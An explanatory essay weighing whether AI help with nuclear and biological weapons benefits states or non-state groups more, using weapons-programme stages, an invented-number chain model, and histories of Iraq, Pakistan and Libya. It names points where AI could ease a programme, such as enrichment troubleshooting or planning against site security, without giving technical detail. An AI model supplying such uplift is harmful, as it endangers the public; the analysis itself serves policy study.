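# Who gains most from AI help with weapons: states or non-state groups

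## The argument and the actors it compares

Nuclear and biological weapons can kill on a scale few other weapons approach, and so far governments have built nearly all of them. General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, could change that because they answer technical questions on almost any subject. Since about 2022, researchers, officials and AI companies have worried that these answers might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. How much AI helps depends on who is trying to build the weapon, because a student working alone, a terrorist group with money and a government with a nuclear industry lack different things, and AI can supply only some of them.

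The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think tank report on AI and global security, states that by May 2026 the leading AI systems could query large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific and technical material, and help users plan multi-step scientific tasks, although their performance was uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that they match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but cautions that the effect of such abilities on real risk remains very uncertain.

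### The argument, step by step

A common argument holds that AI helps small groups towards biological weapons and states towards nuclear ones. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post about the falling price of dangerous AI systems, contains a plain version of it. Expertise, on this account, makes up most of the cost of a biological weapon, and the laboratory is within a small group's means. Take the cost of expertise away from a nuclear weapon, and the cost of enrichment and heavy industry remains. Written out in full, the argument runs:

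1. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which means enriched uranium or separated plutonium.
2. Producing fissile material takes an industrial programme, and only a state can build and run one.
3. AI supplies knowledge. It does not supply material or plant.
4. So only a state can turn AI's nuclear help into a weapon.
5. A biological weapon needs much less plant and much more skill.
6. So AI's biological help does most for small groups, which can get the plant and lack the skill.

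Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction behind a nuclear explosion. To get it, a programme has to enrich uranium, raising the share of one isotope, or run reactors and separate plutonium from the spent fuel. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) is a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It treats acquiring and processing fissile material as the fundamental obstacle to a nuclear weapon, and notes that AI cannot produce the material.

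An actor needs more than material to make a weapon. Bajema and Zarka divide the path into research and development, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, weaponisation, and delivery. Weaponisation means turning the material or biological agent into a working device. An actor has to complete every stage, so failing or stalling at one, the bottleneck, holds up the whole effort, whatever the actor gains at the others. The argument above is a claim about which stage is the bottleneck for each kind of actor.

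Weaponisation can take place in small laboratories, where outsiders rarely see it. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that monitoring has therefore long concentrated on the production of fissile material, which slows a programme and makes it easier to detect. The main instrument is safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to track nuclear material, with seals, cameras and checks of operating records. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept safeguards at their civilian sites. AI companies also use the word "safeguards" for the protections they build into their products, which are more clearly called "model safeguards".

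In biology, skill matters more, and much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and by working beside others, and which written instructions do not fully convey. This is a weak point in the argument, because the conclusion follows only if the knowledge AI supplies is nearly the same as the skill small groups lack. If that skill is mostly tacit, even excellent instructions from AI may help a small group very little. Bajema and Zarka think that AI can codify some expert insight and suggest fixes when something goes wrong, but that it cannot replace hands-on experience. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is less confident that the barrier will hold, since AI already automates parts of biological research and some laboratory skills may spread as a result. It too calls the evidence limited and contested.

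The nuclear half of the argument has a different gap. Even if only a state can turn AI's nuclear help into a weapon, that doesn't show how much AI would help. If states are also held back by a lack of nuclear material, advice may help even them very little, and AI might bring nobody much closer to a nuclear weapon. Allison and Herzog argue instead that AI could guide a state's work on enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium), and so help it produce the material. They give reasons for this but no experimental evidence.

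Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to make or use a weapon that AI gives over what the actor could do without it. If a textbook and a web search would have taken someone just as far, the uplift is zero, even if the AI's answer looks alarming. Raising the ceiling is AI help that lets an already skilled actor do something more dangerous. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to less skilled actors and treat raising the ceiling as its counterpart. A comparison between terrorists and states needs the wider definition, because a government with a thousand physicists can receive uplift too.

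The two effects may also come from different tools. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink for the view that language models mainly remove barriers, while specialised biological design tools extend what sophisticated actors can do. In his view, combining them could give many more people those extended capabilities. A sharp division between help for novices and help for experts may therefore not last.

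### From the lone novice to the nuclear power

A lone novice has no relevant training, no laboratory and only private money. Such a person can learn about a weapon only from public AI systems and the internet. Public AI systems sometimes give plausible but false answers, which a novice has no good way to identify. Many of the specialists Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that someone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably could not carry out the answers.

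A trained individual, such as a biologist with a laboratory job, can judge an AI's answers and already has some of the tacit knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats an estimate by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that in 2022 only about 30,000 people worldwide had the skills to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus. The figure is rough, but it explains why so much of the worry about biology concerns novices. If AI brought ordinary science graduates up to that level, the number of capable people could rise many times over. By contrast, a lone individual with nuclear training still could not build a weapon without fissile material.

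An organised group has money, members and a division of labour that a novice lacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, is the usual example. AI could matter less to such a group than to a novice, because the group can recruit experts, or more, because it can buy the equipment needed to act on the advice.

A newcomer state has no nuclear weapons but has, or could build, the industry for a weapons programme. Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) counts over 30 countries with commercial nuclear power and nine with nuclear weapons, so more than twenty have reactors but no nuclear weapons. This is a rough guide to which states could become newcomers, because a power reactor does not come with an enrichment or reprocessing plant and, as the same paper argues, civilian programmes do not inevitably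 lead to weapons.

Governments that do want the option can hedge (build up ability lawfully under a civilian programme while putting off the decision), hide (work towards a weapon in secret) or sprint (race for one openly). Allison and Herzog take these three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. AI might be more useful to a government that hides than to one that sprints, because a secret programme has reason to keep its staff small.

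An established nuclear power already has weapons, along with the material, working designs and decades of data behind them. AI can only help it improve its arsenal, either by adding more advanced weapons, such as new types of warhead, or by making the arsenal cheaper and more reliable.

These actors would also use different AI. Bajema and Zarka expect advanced states to build their own models and train them on curated or classified data, while non-state actors and poorer states rely on publicly available ones. Safeguards on a public model don't constrain a government that has trained its own. A poor newcomer state may also be closer to an organised group than to an established nuclear power, at least in the AI it can use. *Converging Risks* points to state-backed proxies and private contractors, long familiar from cyber operations, which further blur the line between state and non-state actors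 because a government can act through them while denying that it does.

### Two cases the argument leaves out

Two kinds of actor and two kinds of weapon make four cases, and the usual version of the argument covers two of them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | Covered. A state can produce fissile material, so AI's knowledge can contribute to a finished weapon. | Passed over. A state can have laboratories, trained staff and secrecy; AI could raise the ceiling. |
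| **Non-state actor** | Passed over in part. A group cannot produce fissile material, but it might steal some. | Covered. A small group can get the plant and lacks the skill, which AI may or may not supply. |

The argument leaves out state biological programmes because it treats biology as the field of small groups. But its premises also allow governments to use the same help, and governments already have staff and equipment to act on it. Bajema and Zarka describe a shift in what states might want from biological weapons, from Cold War battlefield use towards covert, targeted or deniable operations. AI could help such a programme even if it never aimed at mass casualties. The argument assigns nuclear help to states and biological help to terrorists. If states gain more than small groups in biology too, the second half of that division is wrong, even if every small group gains something.

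The argument also omits theft. Its second premise concerns *producing* fissile material, so the conclusion that only states can use nuclear help holds only if there is no other way to get the material. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judge that a non-state actor probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon. They do not rule out a crude device, which a group might be able to build using information that is already public. The main obstacle is then getting the material, most of which states keep behind guards and fortified barriers. AI would help such a group, if at all, by helping it defeat a site's security rather than design a bomb.

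The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) takes the same view of the bottleneck. The Forum is the AI developers' own body, and it funded the series of workshops that produced both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Forum also concludes that it may make more sense to focus on strengthening nuclear sites than on the abilities of AI models. This would leave most of the work to someone other than the developers, but the conclusion may still be right.

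Besides nuclear weapons, both papers consider sabotage of a nuclear plant, and *Converging Risks* adds "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Such attacks could do great harm, but they need no weapon-usable fissile material, so the argument about who can build a nuclear weapon does not apply to them.

### Who gains, and who gets the attention

People discussing the argument tend to conflate two questions. One is the factual question of whether states or non-state actors gain more ability from AI. The other is whether focusing on terrorists when assessing risk leads people to give state nuclear programmes too little weight.

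It is hard to establish who gains most, because the gains can't be measured on a single scale. AI might give a very large number of novices a slightly better chance of success, and save two or three governments several years. The danger also depends on intent as well as ability. Bajema and Zarka stress intent, and point out that actors with both the means and the will to use weapons of mass destruction have been rare. A large gain for a government that does not want a bomb changes little for the time being.

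Much recent writing concerns AI and biology, especially the novice whom a chatbot might help. Bajema and Zarka give the clearest warning about this focus, asking whether it leads policymakers to overlook equally serious nuclear and chemical risks. Allison and Herzog find a good deal of scholarship on AI and nuclear command and control, strategic stability and escalation, but relatively little systematic research on whether language models help new states get nuclear weapons.

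The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable of over 60 participants from government, industry and research. They sorted the uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight groups, including early warning, planning, communications and maintenance. All eight concern running or improving a nuclear enterprise, and none covers a newcomer's path to a first weapon. One roundtable proves little about a whole field, but it shows that a nuclear discussion can centre on states and still leave out newcomer states.

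The gap also has a practical cause. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops said that assessing AI's help with nuclear weapons takes deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum therefore focused on an earlier step, the security of civilian nuclear materials and sites. That was a sensible way to make progress, but it limited the study to thieves and saboteurs and left out governments that make their own material.

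Even if states clearly gain more from AI help with weapons, it doesn't follow that they get too little attention. Safeguards inspectors and national intelligence services already watch for new nuclear programmes, and an AI company may be better able to stop a novice than to stop a government. Anyone claiming neglect would have to show that inspectors and intelligence services miss something AI developers could catch, for instance through capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger protections.

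## What AI can and cannot supply at each bottleneck

At any stage of a weapons programme, an actor can lack knowledge (facts and methods that someone could write down), material, plant (facilities and equipment), hands-on skill, or organisation (the ability to retain people, funding and secrecy for the length of the programme). AI supplies knowledge directly, but it affects the other four only when people or machines act on what it produces.

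Bajema and Zarka examine the five stages of a programme for each kind of weapon, using interviews, a workshop and a survey of specialists. The table sorts their findings by the kind of obstacle. Its assessments of AI simplify those findings, because Bajema and Zarka describe opportunities and barriers without grading them.

| Stage | Nuclear: main obstacle | Can AI ease it? | Biological: main obstacle | Can AI ease it? |
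|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Knowledge, partly secret | Somewhat | Knowledge, then laboratory testing | Yes, more than at any other stage |
| **Acquisition** | Material and plant | Little | Access to controlled agents | Somewhat, by telling beginners what they need |
| **Production** | Plant and organisation | Somewhat, for a state that has a plant | Skill and scale | Somewhat, for well-equipped teams |
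| **Weaponisation** | Skill and testing | Somewhat, through simulation | Skill in handling living material | Little |
| **Delivery** | Engineering and organisation | Somewhat, mostly for states with missiles | Unpredictable conditions | Somewhat, in planning |

### Nuclear weapons

Anyone can read the basic science of nuclear weapons, but governments keep the critical design details classified. An AI model trained on public text can explain the science but can only guess at the details. AI can also help with simulations and the analysis of large datasets if good data exist. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought AI might automate parts of weapons research that already have a lot of data, such as simulating explosions and studying how weapons age.

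Established nuclear powers hold nearly all of the data needed to train a model or check its answers. Yet Bajema and Zarka see limited use for AI there, because those states have already refined their designs. They think newcomer states might gain more, since they have plenty of unsolved problems, even though they have hardly any data. At every stage, they add, a government may see little point in trying a new and less predictable method, because many of the engineering problems in weapons work have had good solutions for decades.

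The obstacles to acquisition and production are physical. A programme needs source material, specialised equipment, industrial sites and a workforce to run them. AI can help staff manage purchasing, plan maintenance and run a plant more efficiently, but these uses don't help an actor without a plant.

For a state, though, part of the material obstacle is a lack of knowledge. A government with money and land can build a plant and then spend years getting it to work, and advice could plausibly shorten those years. Allison and Herzog's claim that AI could guide enrichment and reprocessing matters most here, since faster troubleshooting would speed up the stage that holds a programme back. The specialists Bajema and Zarka surveyed also saw some potential in this, but named poor data and the complexity of the process as limits. Past programmes give a better idea of how much time was lost to missing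 knowledge.

Weaponisation depends more on skill. AI can improve the simulations that designers use, but a design that works in simulation may fail in an experiment. People learn to assemble and maintain nuclear systems largely through practice, and a government can give a team years to practise. At the delivery stage, AI may improve missile guidance and operational planning, which mostly benefits states that already have missiles.

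Bajema and Zarka conclude that, across all five stages, AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme. This fits the claim that small groups remain shut out, and it suggests that even states may get little help from AI with nuclear weapons.

### Biological weapons

AI has more to offer at the start of a biological programme. Companies and universities have digitised a large part of biology for medicine and agriculture, so AI models have far more data to train on than in nuclear engineering. They can search the literature, suggest ideas and predict some properties of proteins. But living systems behave unpredictably, and only laboratory work can show whether a design does what the model predicted.

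Biological weapons differ most from nuclear weapons at the acquisition stage. Much of the equipment is ordinary commercial biotechnology, which governments cannot restrict as tightly as enrichment technology. Governments do control access to dangerous agents, and this remains an obstacle. AI can tell a beginner what a project would require, but the beginner still has to obtain it.

Production takes skill, especially at larger scale. AI helps here mostly through automated equipment, so Bajema and Zarka's specialists expected well-resourced actors to benefit most. AI can do even less to ease weaponisation, because the living material has to survive and stay effective outside the laboratory. This work also has few civilian uses, so it has produced little data for a model to learn from.

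AI can help plan delivery, but the environment remains hard to predict. Bajema and Zarka also worry that an attacker might spread false information to deepen the panic after a small attack. This would need neither a laboratory nor biological skill, and it would make the attack more damaging but no more likely to work.

Bajema and Zarka are more expansive about AI in their appendix tables than in their main text. They list possible uses at all five biological stages and suggest in the accompanying remarks that AI might shorten whole programmes. They did not test any of these uses, and they stress that each depends on good data. The main text is the better guide to how much AI changes now, because it covers the obstacles that would remain.

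This weakens the claim that AI's help with biological weapons benefits small groups most. AI helps most with early research, but much of the skill they lack is in production and weaponisation. A group could get excellent help with research and still fail at the same later stage as it would have without AI.

### A chain model with invented numbers

A simple model makes it easier to compare actors who face different obstacles. It treats a weapons attempt as a chain of three links:

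chance of success = knowledge × material × organisation

Each link is a probability. "Knowledge" is the chance that the actor knows enough, including hands-on skill. "Material" is the chance that it gets the material and plant it needs, and "organisation" is the chance that it holds together long enough to finish. Multiplying the three represents a bottleneck, because one link near zero keeps the product near zero.

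All the numbers in the next table are invented. They show how the model behaves and are not estimates of any real risk.

| | Group, nuclear | Newcomer state, nuclear | Group, biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge without AI | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Material | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Organisation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Chance of success without AI** | 0.00004 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Knowledge with AI | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
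| **Chance of success with AI** | 0.00008 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| **Gain per attempt** | 0.00004 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Attempts a year | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **Gain per year** | 0.000008 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

AI doubles the nuclear group's knowledge, but this adds only 0.00004 to its chance of success, or one extra success per 25,000 attempts. The gain per attempt is the rise in knowledge multiplied by the other two links. For the nuclear group, those two links multiply to 0.0002, so even perfect knowledge would give it only a one in 5,000 chance of success.

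Which of the other two actors gains more from AI depends on whether the gain is measured in relative or absolute terms. AI quadruples the biological group's chance of success and raises the newcomer state's by only a third. But the state's absolute gain per attempt is four times as large (0.06 against 0.015), because its other links are strong enough for it to use the extra knowledge.

Attempt rates can cancel that difference, because the ranking depends as much on how often each actor tries as on how much AI helps it. In the example, a newcomer state tries once in twenty years and a group once in five. Multiplying each gain by the number of attempts per year gives 0.003 extra successes a year in both cases, or about one every 330 years. AI's biological help to groups would add more successes than its help to states if groups tried twice as often, and fewer if two newcomer states tried every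 twenty years instead of one.

Both rates are hard to know. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, put the known attempts by terrorists to acquire a nuclear weapon or its material at three to six over the previous fifteen years, or 0.2 to 0.4 a year. He noted that the true number could be higher if some attempts had gone undetected. His count does not cover biological attempts, and the model's 0.2 for those groups was chosen only for convenience.

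AI might also change the attempt rate. Bunn expects groups to try more often when they think they are likely to succeed. A chatbot that gave a group false confidence could therefore lead to more attempts without making any single attempt more likely to work. Most of the extra attempts would fail, but a few might succeed.

The model includes only AI's effect on knowledge, but AI could also change the organisation link by letting a smaller team do the same work. It could also make organisation harder. Bajema and Zarka point out that specialists in AI and in nuclear engineering rarely work in the same teams, and that bureaucracy can slow or derail an attempt to combine them. The model also counts every success equally, so equal numbers in the last row do not mean equal expected deaths. A government that succeeds may keep its weapon for decades as a deterrent, while a terrorist group that succeeds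 probably intends to use what it has made.

### How much time AI could save

For a state, the time AI saves may be a more natural measure than the increase in its chance of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme takes ten years, including three for design and troubleshooting. If AI doubled the speed of that work, the programme would take 8.5 years, a saving of 15 percent. Even if AI cut design and troubleshooting to nothing, seven years of building and production would remain.

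This arithmetic holds only if the tasks are done one after another, but a government can have one team work on the design while another builds the plant. If the design would have been ready before the material anyway, finishing it sooner saves no time. Faster troubleshooting at the plant does save time, because the rest of the programme has to wait for it. A state would therefore gain more from AI that helps engineers fix a faulty production process than from AI that helps physicists with a design.

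A year and a half might matter a great deal to a government working in secret, because each extra year gives inspectors and intelligence services another chance to find the programme. How much it matters depends on how likely they are to find it in a given year, and estimating that requires a model of detection.

### Could a group steal the material?

The nuclear group does badly in the example almost entirely because its material link is set at 0.001. A critic could argue that this figure is far too low because theft is easier than it implies.

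Bunn's model shows what happens if the objector is right. It is also a chain, which multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chances that a group acquires a weapon or material, turns it into a working bomb, and delivers and detonates it. Acquisition covers theft by outsiders or insiders, black-market purchase, and deliberate supply by a state. In one set of values that Bunn calls plausible, two capable groups together make 0.6 attempts a year. Acquisition succeeds in about 20 percent of attempts, conversion in 40 percent of the remaining cases, and delivery in 70 percent of those. Each attempt then has about a 5.6 percent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, which makes the chance of an explosion about 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years.

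Bunn's acquisition figure is 0.2, two hundred times the 0.001 in the invented example. With his figure and everything else unchanged, the nuclear group's chance of success per attempt is 0.008, and doubling its knowledge adds another 0.008. At 0.2 attempts a year, the yearly gain is 0.0016, about half that of the newcomer state. At Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year, it is 0.0048, which is more than the state's. So the claim that AI's nuclear help goes to states depends heavily on nuclear material being very hard to steal.

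We cannot tell from the historical record which figure is closer. Bunn found no confirmed theft of nuclear material that terrorists had clearly instigated. But if each attempt had a one in five chance of success, six attempts would all fail about 26 percent of the time. The absence of a terrorist nuclear attack in the twenty years since he wrote is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even with a yearly risk of 3.4 percent, there is about an even chance of twenty years without one. Bunn did not claim much precision for his values. He noted that informed estimates of the ten-year risk ranged from 1 to 50 percent, and that halving both the acquisition and conversion figures would lower his own result to 8 percent.

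Other analysts think the chance is much lower. The political scientist John Mueller considers a terrorist atomic bomb very unlikely and says policymakers have become obsessed with it. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, describes his view in order to dispute it. Michael Levi, in a book on nuclear terrorism that the Arms Control Association reviewed, stresses that a plot fails if defenders stop it at any one step. Several mediocre layers of defence may therefore work quite well together. If a plot has four independent steps, each with an even chance of success, it succeeds about 6 percent of the time.

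Experts at the workshops that Lackner and Kara describe expected AI to help mainly with planning, by drawing conclusions from large amounts of scattered information. Some doubted that the newest models add much to what older software could do. Someone would still have to get into the best-protected sites. The Frontier Model Forum says AI could accelerate existing threats, but thinks physical barriers and mature security reduce the danger in a way that has no equivalent in biology.

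This reply holds only until a group steals nuclear material. The group would then have passed its bottleneck, and AI help with the remaining technical work could matter a lot. AI's nuclear uplift to non-state groups therefore stays low only if the material is well secured, and governments have to maintain that security whatever AI developers do.

### Could automated manufacturing shrink the plant?

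The argument also assumes that AI supplies no production equipment. That may become less true as people combine AI with robotics and 3D printing. Bajema and Zarka think this combination could shorten timelines, reduce the space that production needs, make a programme harder to detect and replace some hands-on skill. They consider it more worrying than AI alone because automated machines turn digital designs into physical objects.

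Officials worried about 3D printing before current AI systems existed. *Dual-use Distinguishability* (2019), an article on 3D printing in nuclear programmes, describes a 2017 warning from the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons that better printing could open worrying new routes to the bomb. An advisory board to the US Defense Department had speculated that states might use the technology to move towards a weapon faster and more secretly.

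The same article gives two reasons to doubt that printing will have such dramatic effects. Automated precision machine tools, an earlier and similar technology, had little observable effect on relations between states with nuclear programmes. Digital manufacturing might also make peaceful activity easier to recognise, and so help a government show that it is not building a weapon. The first reason is only partly reassuring, because it concerns rivalry and conflict between states and has little bearing on how quickly anyone could build a bomb. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, were also once a new production technology, and they led some governments to consider or use military force against the plants that housed them.

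The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka consulted expected 3D printing to bring modest gains for non-nuclear parts and manufacturing efficiency, but were sceptical about its use for the most specialised components. A printer shapes material that someone already has, so it cannot enrich uranium, though it might help an industrial state make some of the parts for an enrichment plant.

If automation of this kind raised the newcomer state's material link in the chain model from 0.5 to 0.6, on top of the gain in knowledge, the state's chance of success would rise from 0.24 to 0.288. For the nuclear group, even a tenfold improvement in the material link, from 0.001 to 0.01, would leave a chance of one in 2,500 before any gain in knowledge. Automated manufacturing would therefore strengthen the conclusion that AI's nuclear help goes to states, even though it would weaken the premise that AI cannot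 supply industrial plant. Only a far more radical technology that let a small group produce fissile material would threaten that conclusion.

### Does biological skill favour trained teams?

The biological group's figures assume that AI can raise its knowledge from 0.05 to 0.2. But the knowledge link combines written knowledge with hands-on skill, and AI provides much more of the first. If the group scores 0.5 on written knowledge and 0.1 on skill, the two multiply to the same 0.05. Perfect instructions would raise written knowledge to 1 but leave skill unchanged. The knowledge link would then reach 0.1, and the group's chance of success would rise from 0.005 to 0.01. Its yearly gain would fall to 0.001, a third of the newcomer state's.

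A trained team would gain more from the same help. If its knowledge and organisation links are each 0.4 and its material link is still 0.5, adding 0.15 to its knowledge, as AI did for the group in the table, raises its chance of success by 0.03, twice the group's gain. This example is still invented, but it agrees with the specialists Bajema and Zarka consulted, who expected the greatest biological uplift to go to state programmes working on new agents and to "mid-level actors", scientists who have laboratory training but lack knowledge of weaponisation. The usual argument overlooks state biological programmes.

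Small groups far outnumber trained teams, so a small gain for each group could add up to a larger total, but only if many of them try. Tacit knowledge holds back nuclear programmes as well as biological ones, but it is a bigger obstacle for small groups than for governments, because a government can hire experienced people and let them train others for years, and a small group usually can't.

The most serious reply is that AI may come to supply some of the skill itself. A model that helps someone work out why an experiment failed does part of an experienced colleague's job, and only tests with real people can show how much. Robots could also do some of the handwork. Bajema and Zarka accept that combining AI with capable robots could quickly change their assessment. For now, they find that automation in biology demands new practical skills rather than making skill unnecessary, so a group that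 used it would have to find people who could run the machines.

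## State nuclear programmes in history: how far missing knowledge held them back

Governments have been trying to build nuclear weapons since 1942, with very different amounts of outside help. Some began with stolen designs, some bought equipment abroad, and others worked out nearly everything on their own. If missing knowledge was the main obstacle, the best-informed programmes should have been among the fastest, and a government with a good AI adviser might be faster still.

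### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, set out to learn how far a country could get without secret information. Analysts at the time called the next state to get the bomb the "Nth country". According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published newly declassified records of the project, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left a year later.

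They could read only published work, and any computing or technical help had to be unclassified. They had to write to the committee supervising them rather than talk to it, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the job to take a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of work. At the end, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

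The laboratory's reviewers found that its detailed calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' results, according to the Nuclear Museum, but censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

Even if the design was sound, it was a small part of what a country would have needed. The experiment left out engineering and fabrication, and the physicists assumed their imaginary country had the laboratories and factories to build the device. According to the project's report, plutonium production was the major expense. If an AI system had produced the same design in an afternoon, the country would have saved three person-years of physicists' time, but it would still have had to build the industry to produce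 the plutonium and make the device.

When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its staff had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, where American scientists had designed the first bombs, but their first two tests failed. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, attributes the failures partly to inexperience and partly to the designers' wish to try new materials and techniques. A more cautious team might have done better, but it is hard to blame the failures on a lack of information.

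### Programmes slowed down as knowledge spread

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling expected that within 10 or 15 years even countries with relatively little industry would not find a bomb difficult to build. Today nine states have nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks such forecasts go wrong because they treat bomb-building as a purely technical problem. His 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* lists 17 dedicated weapons projects. He dates each from the decision to seek the bomb until the state gave up or succeeded, and usually counts the first successful test as success. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, six ended without a weapon, and Iran's was unresolved when he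 wrote. The three later successes took about 17 years on average.

The times behind that last average differ widely: five years for South Africa, 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea. Hymans also warns that every such list is unreliable because governments conceal what they did, although he finds the same trend in other scholars' lists.

Still, the trend is evidence against the idea that missing knowledge was the main constraint. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each finished within six years, when nuclear energy was a new field. Most states that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years and could draw on decades of published work, yet most of them were slower or failed.

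Hymans blames bad management. A bomb project needs many scientists and engineers to do meticulous work for years, and he argues that they do it well only when political leaders respect their professional standards. Where state institutions are weak, leaders can and often do interfere. A 2013 Carnegie Endowment review of his book describes his contrast between China and Yugoslavia. Mao Zedong gave the Chinese project high priority, and its gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, was free to make good use of his scientists. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's test in 1974, but they did not produce one.

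Other things also changed around 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and governments have since developed export controls, safeguards and inspections, as Hymans himself pointed out in an interview (Keck 2012, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*). Several of the strongest industrial states already had the bomb, so later projects tended to begin in weaker countries and often had to stay secret. In his book, Hymans finds that neither the treaty, alliances, military threats nor money explains the pattern satisfactorily. But 17 cases are too few to separate these causes with much confidence.

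If he is right, an AI adviser would not solve the main problem. It could tell an engineer why a machine had failed, but a dictator could still dismiss the engineer. It might make the project easier to run by letting a government manage with fewer experts, but mistreating those experts would then do more damage.

### Four programmes and their bottlenecks

Iraq, Pakistan, Libya and North Korea all began their projects in 1970 or later, with very different results. The dates in the table come from Hymans, and the last column is inferred from the historians' accounts.

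| Programme | Outcome | Main bottleneck | Would better advice have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iraq, 1982–1991** | Ended by war, close to a weapon | Producing enriched uranium; management | Probably, in getting equipment to work |
| **Pakistan, 1972–1990** | Success | Enrichment and local manufacturing | Yes, perhaps by a few years |
| **Libya, 1970–2003** | Abandoned, far from a weapon | Trained people and working institutions | Very little |
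| **North Korea, 1980–2009** | Success | Unclear | Possibly, after a failed first test |

**Iraq** came closest of the states that failed. Until Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq had more of an aspiration than a programme, according to USC Dornsife. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, and forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon despite what she calls "gross inefficiencies", but the programme ended when it lost the Gulf War.

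Iraq had been unusually successful at buying equipment abroad. But Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh explain in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that its staff needed time to learn to run it. By 1991 Iraq had not solved all the problems of producing material or designing a weapon. An adviser that could help engineers find faults would have been useful. Because the programme was so close to succeeding, saving even a year or two might have changed the outcome.

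Advice would have done less to fix the Iraqi programme's inefficiencies. According to *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, an account of Braut-Hegghammer's later research by CISAC, a Stanford University centre, Saddam Hussein had fragmented the Iraqi state to keep power in his own hands. Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016) summarises her conclusion that he therefore lacked the capacity to manage the programme or monitor its progress. An AI system might have given him a second opinion on his scientists' claims, but only if their reports were honest.

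**Pakistan** began with plenty of written knowledge, because the metallurgist A.Q. Khan had stolen plans for uranium centrifuges from the European company Urenco. According to Montgomery's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned, and did not record why the designers had made their choices. Pakistan dropped its work on a simpler machine to pursue them. Montgomery cites an estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler designs of their own.

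Good advice might therefore have saved Pakistan up to four of its 18 years, mainly by warning against using the stolen plans. But Khan answered to almost nobody, and the uranium programme was competing with a plutonium one, so it is uncertain whether anyone would have listened. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China also gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enriched uranium in 1982. He thinks this did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistan's engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon.

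**Libya** bought equipment it could not use. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Libya, as well as to Iran and North Korea. Khan apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis finds it entirely unclear who in the country could have operated one. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical know-how. According to CISAC, Muammar Gaddafi had damaged his state more than Saddam had, by dismantling its institutions altogether. Gaddafi may also have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. Braut-Hegghammer argued at a seminar at the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, that neither dictator had ever made the bomb his top priority.

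In the chain model, Libya's organisation link was close to zero, so more knowledge would have added little to its chance of success. After 33 years of trying, Libya still had no workforce that could build and run the plant, and hardly anyone for an AI to advise. Even if AI is most useful where trained people are missing, Libya would still have needed people to do that work.

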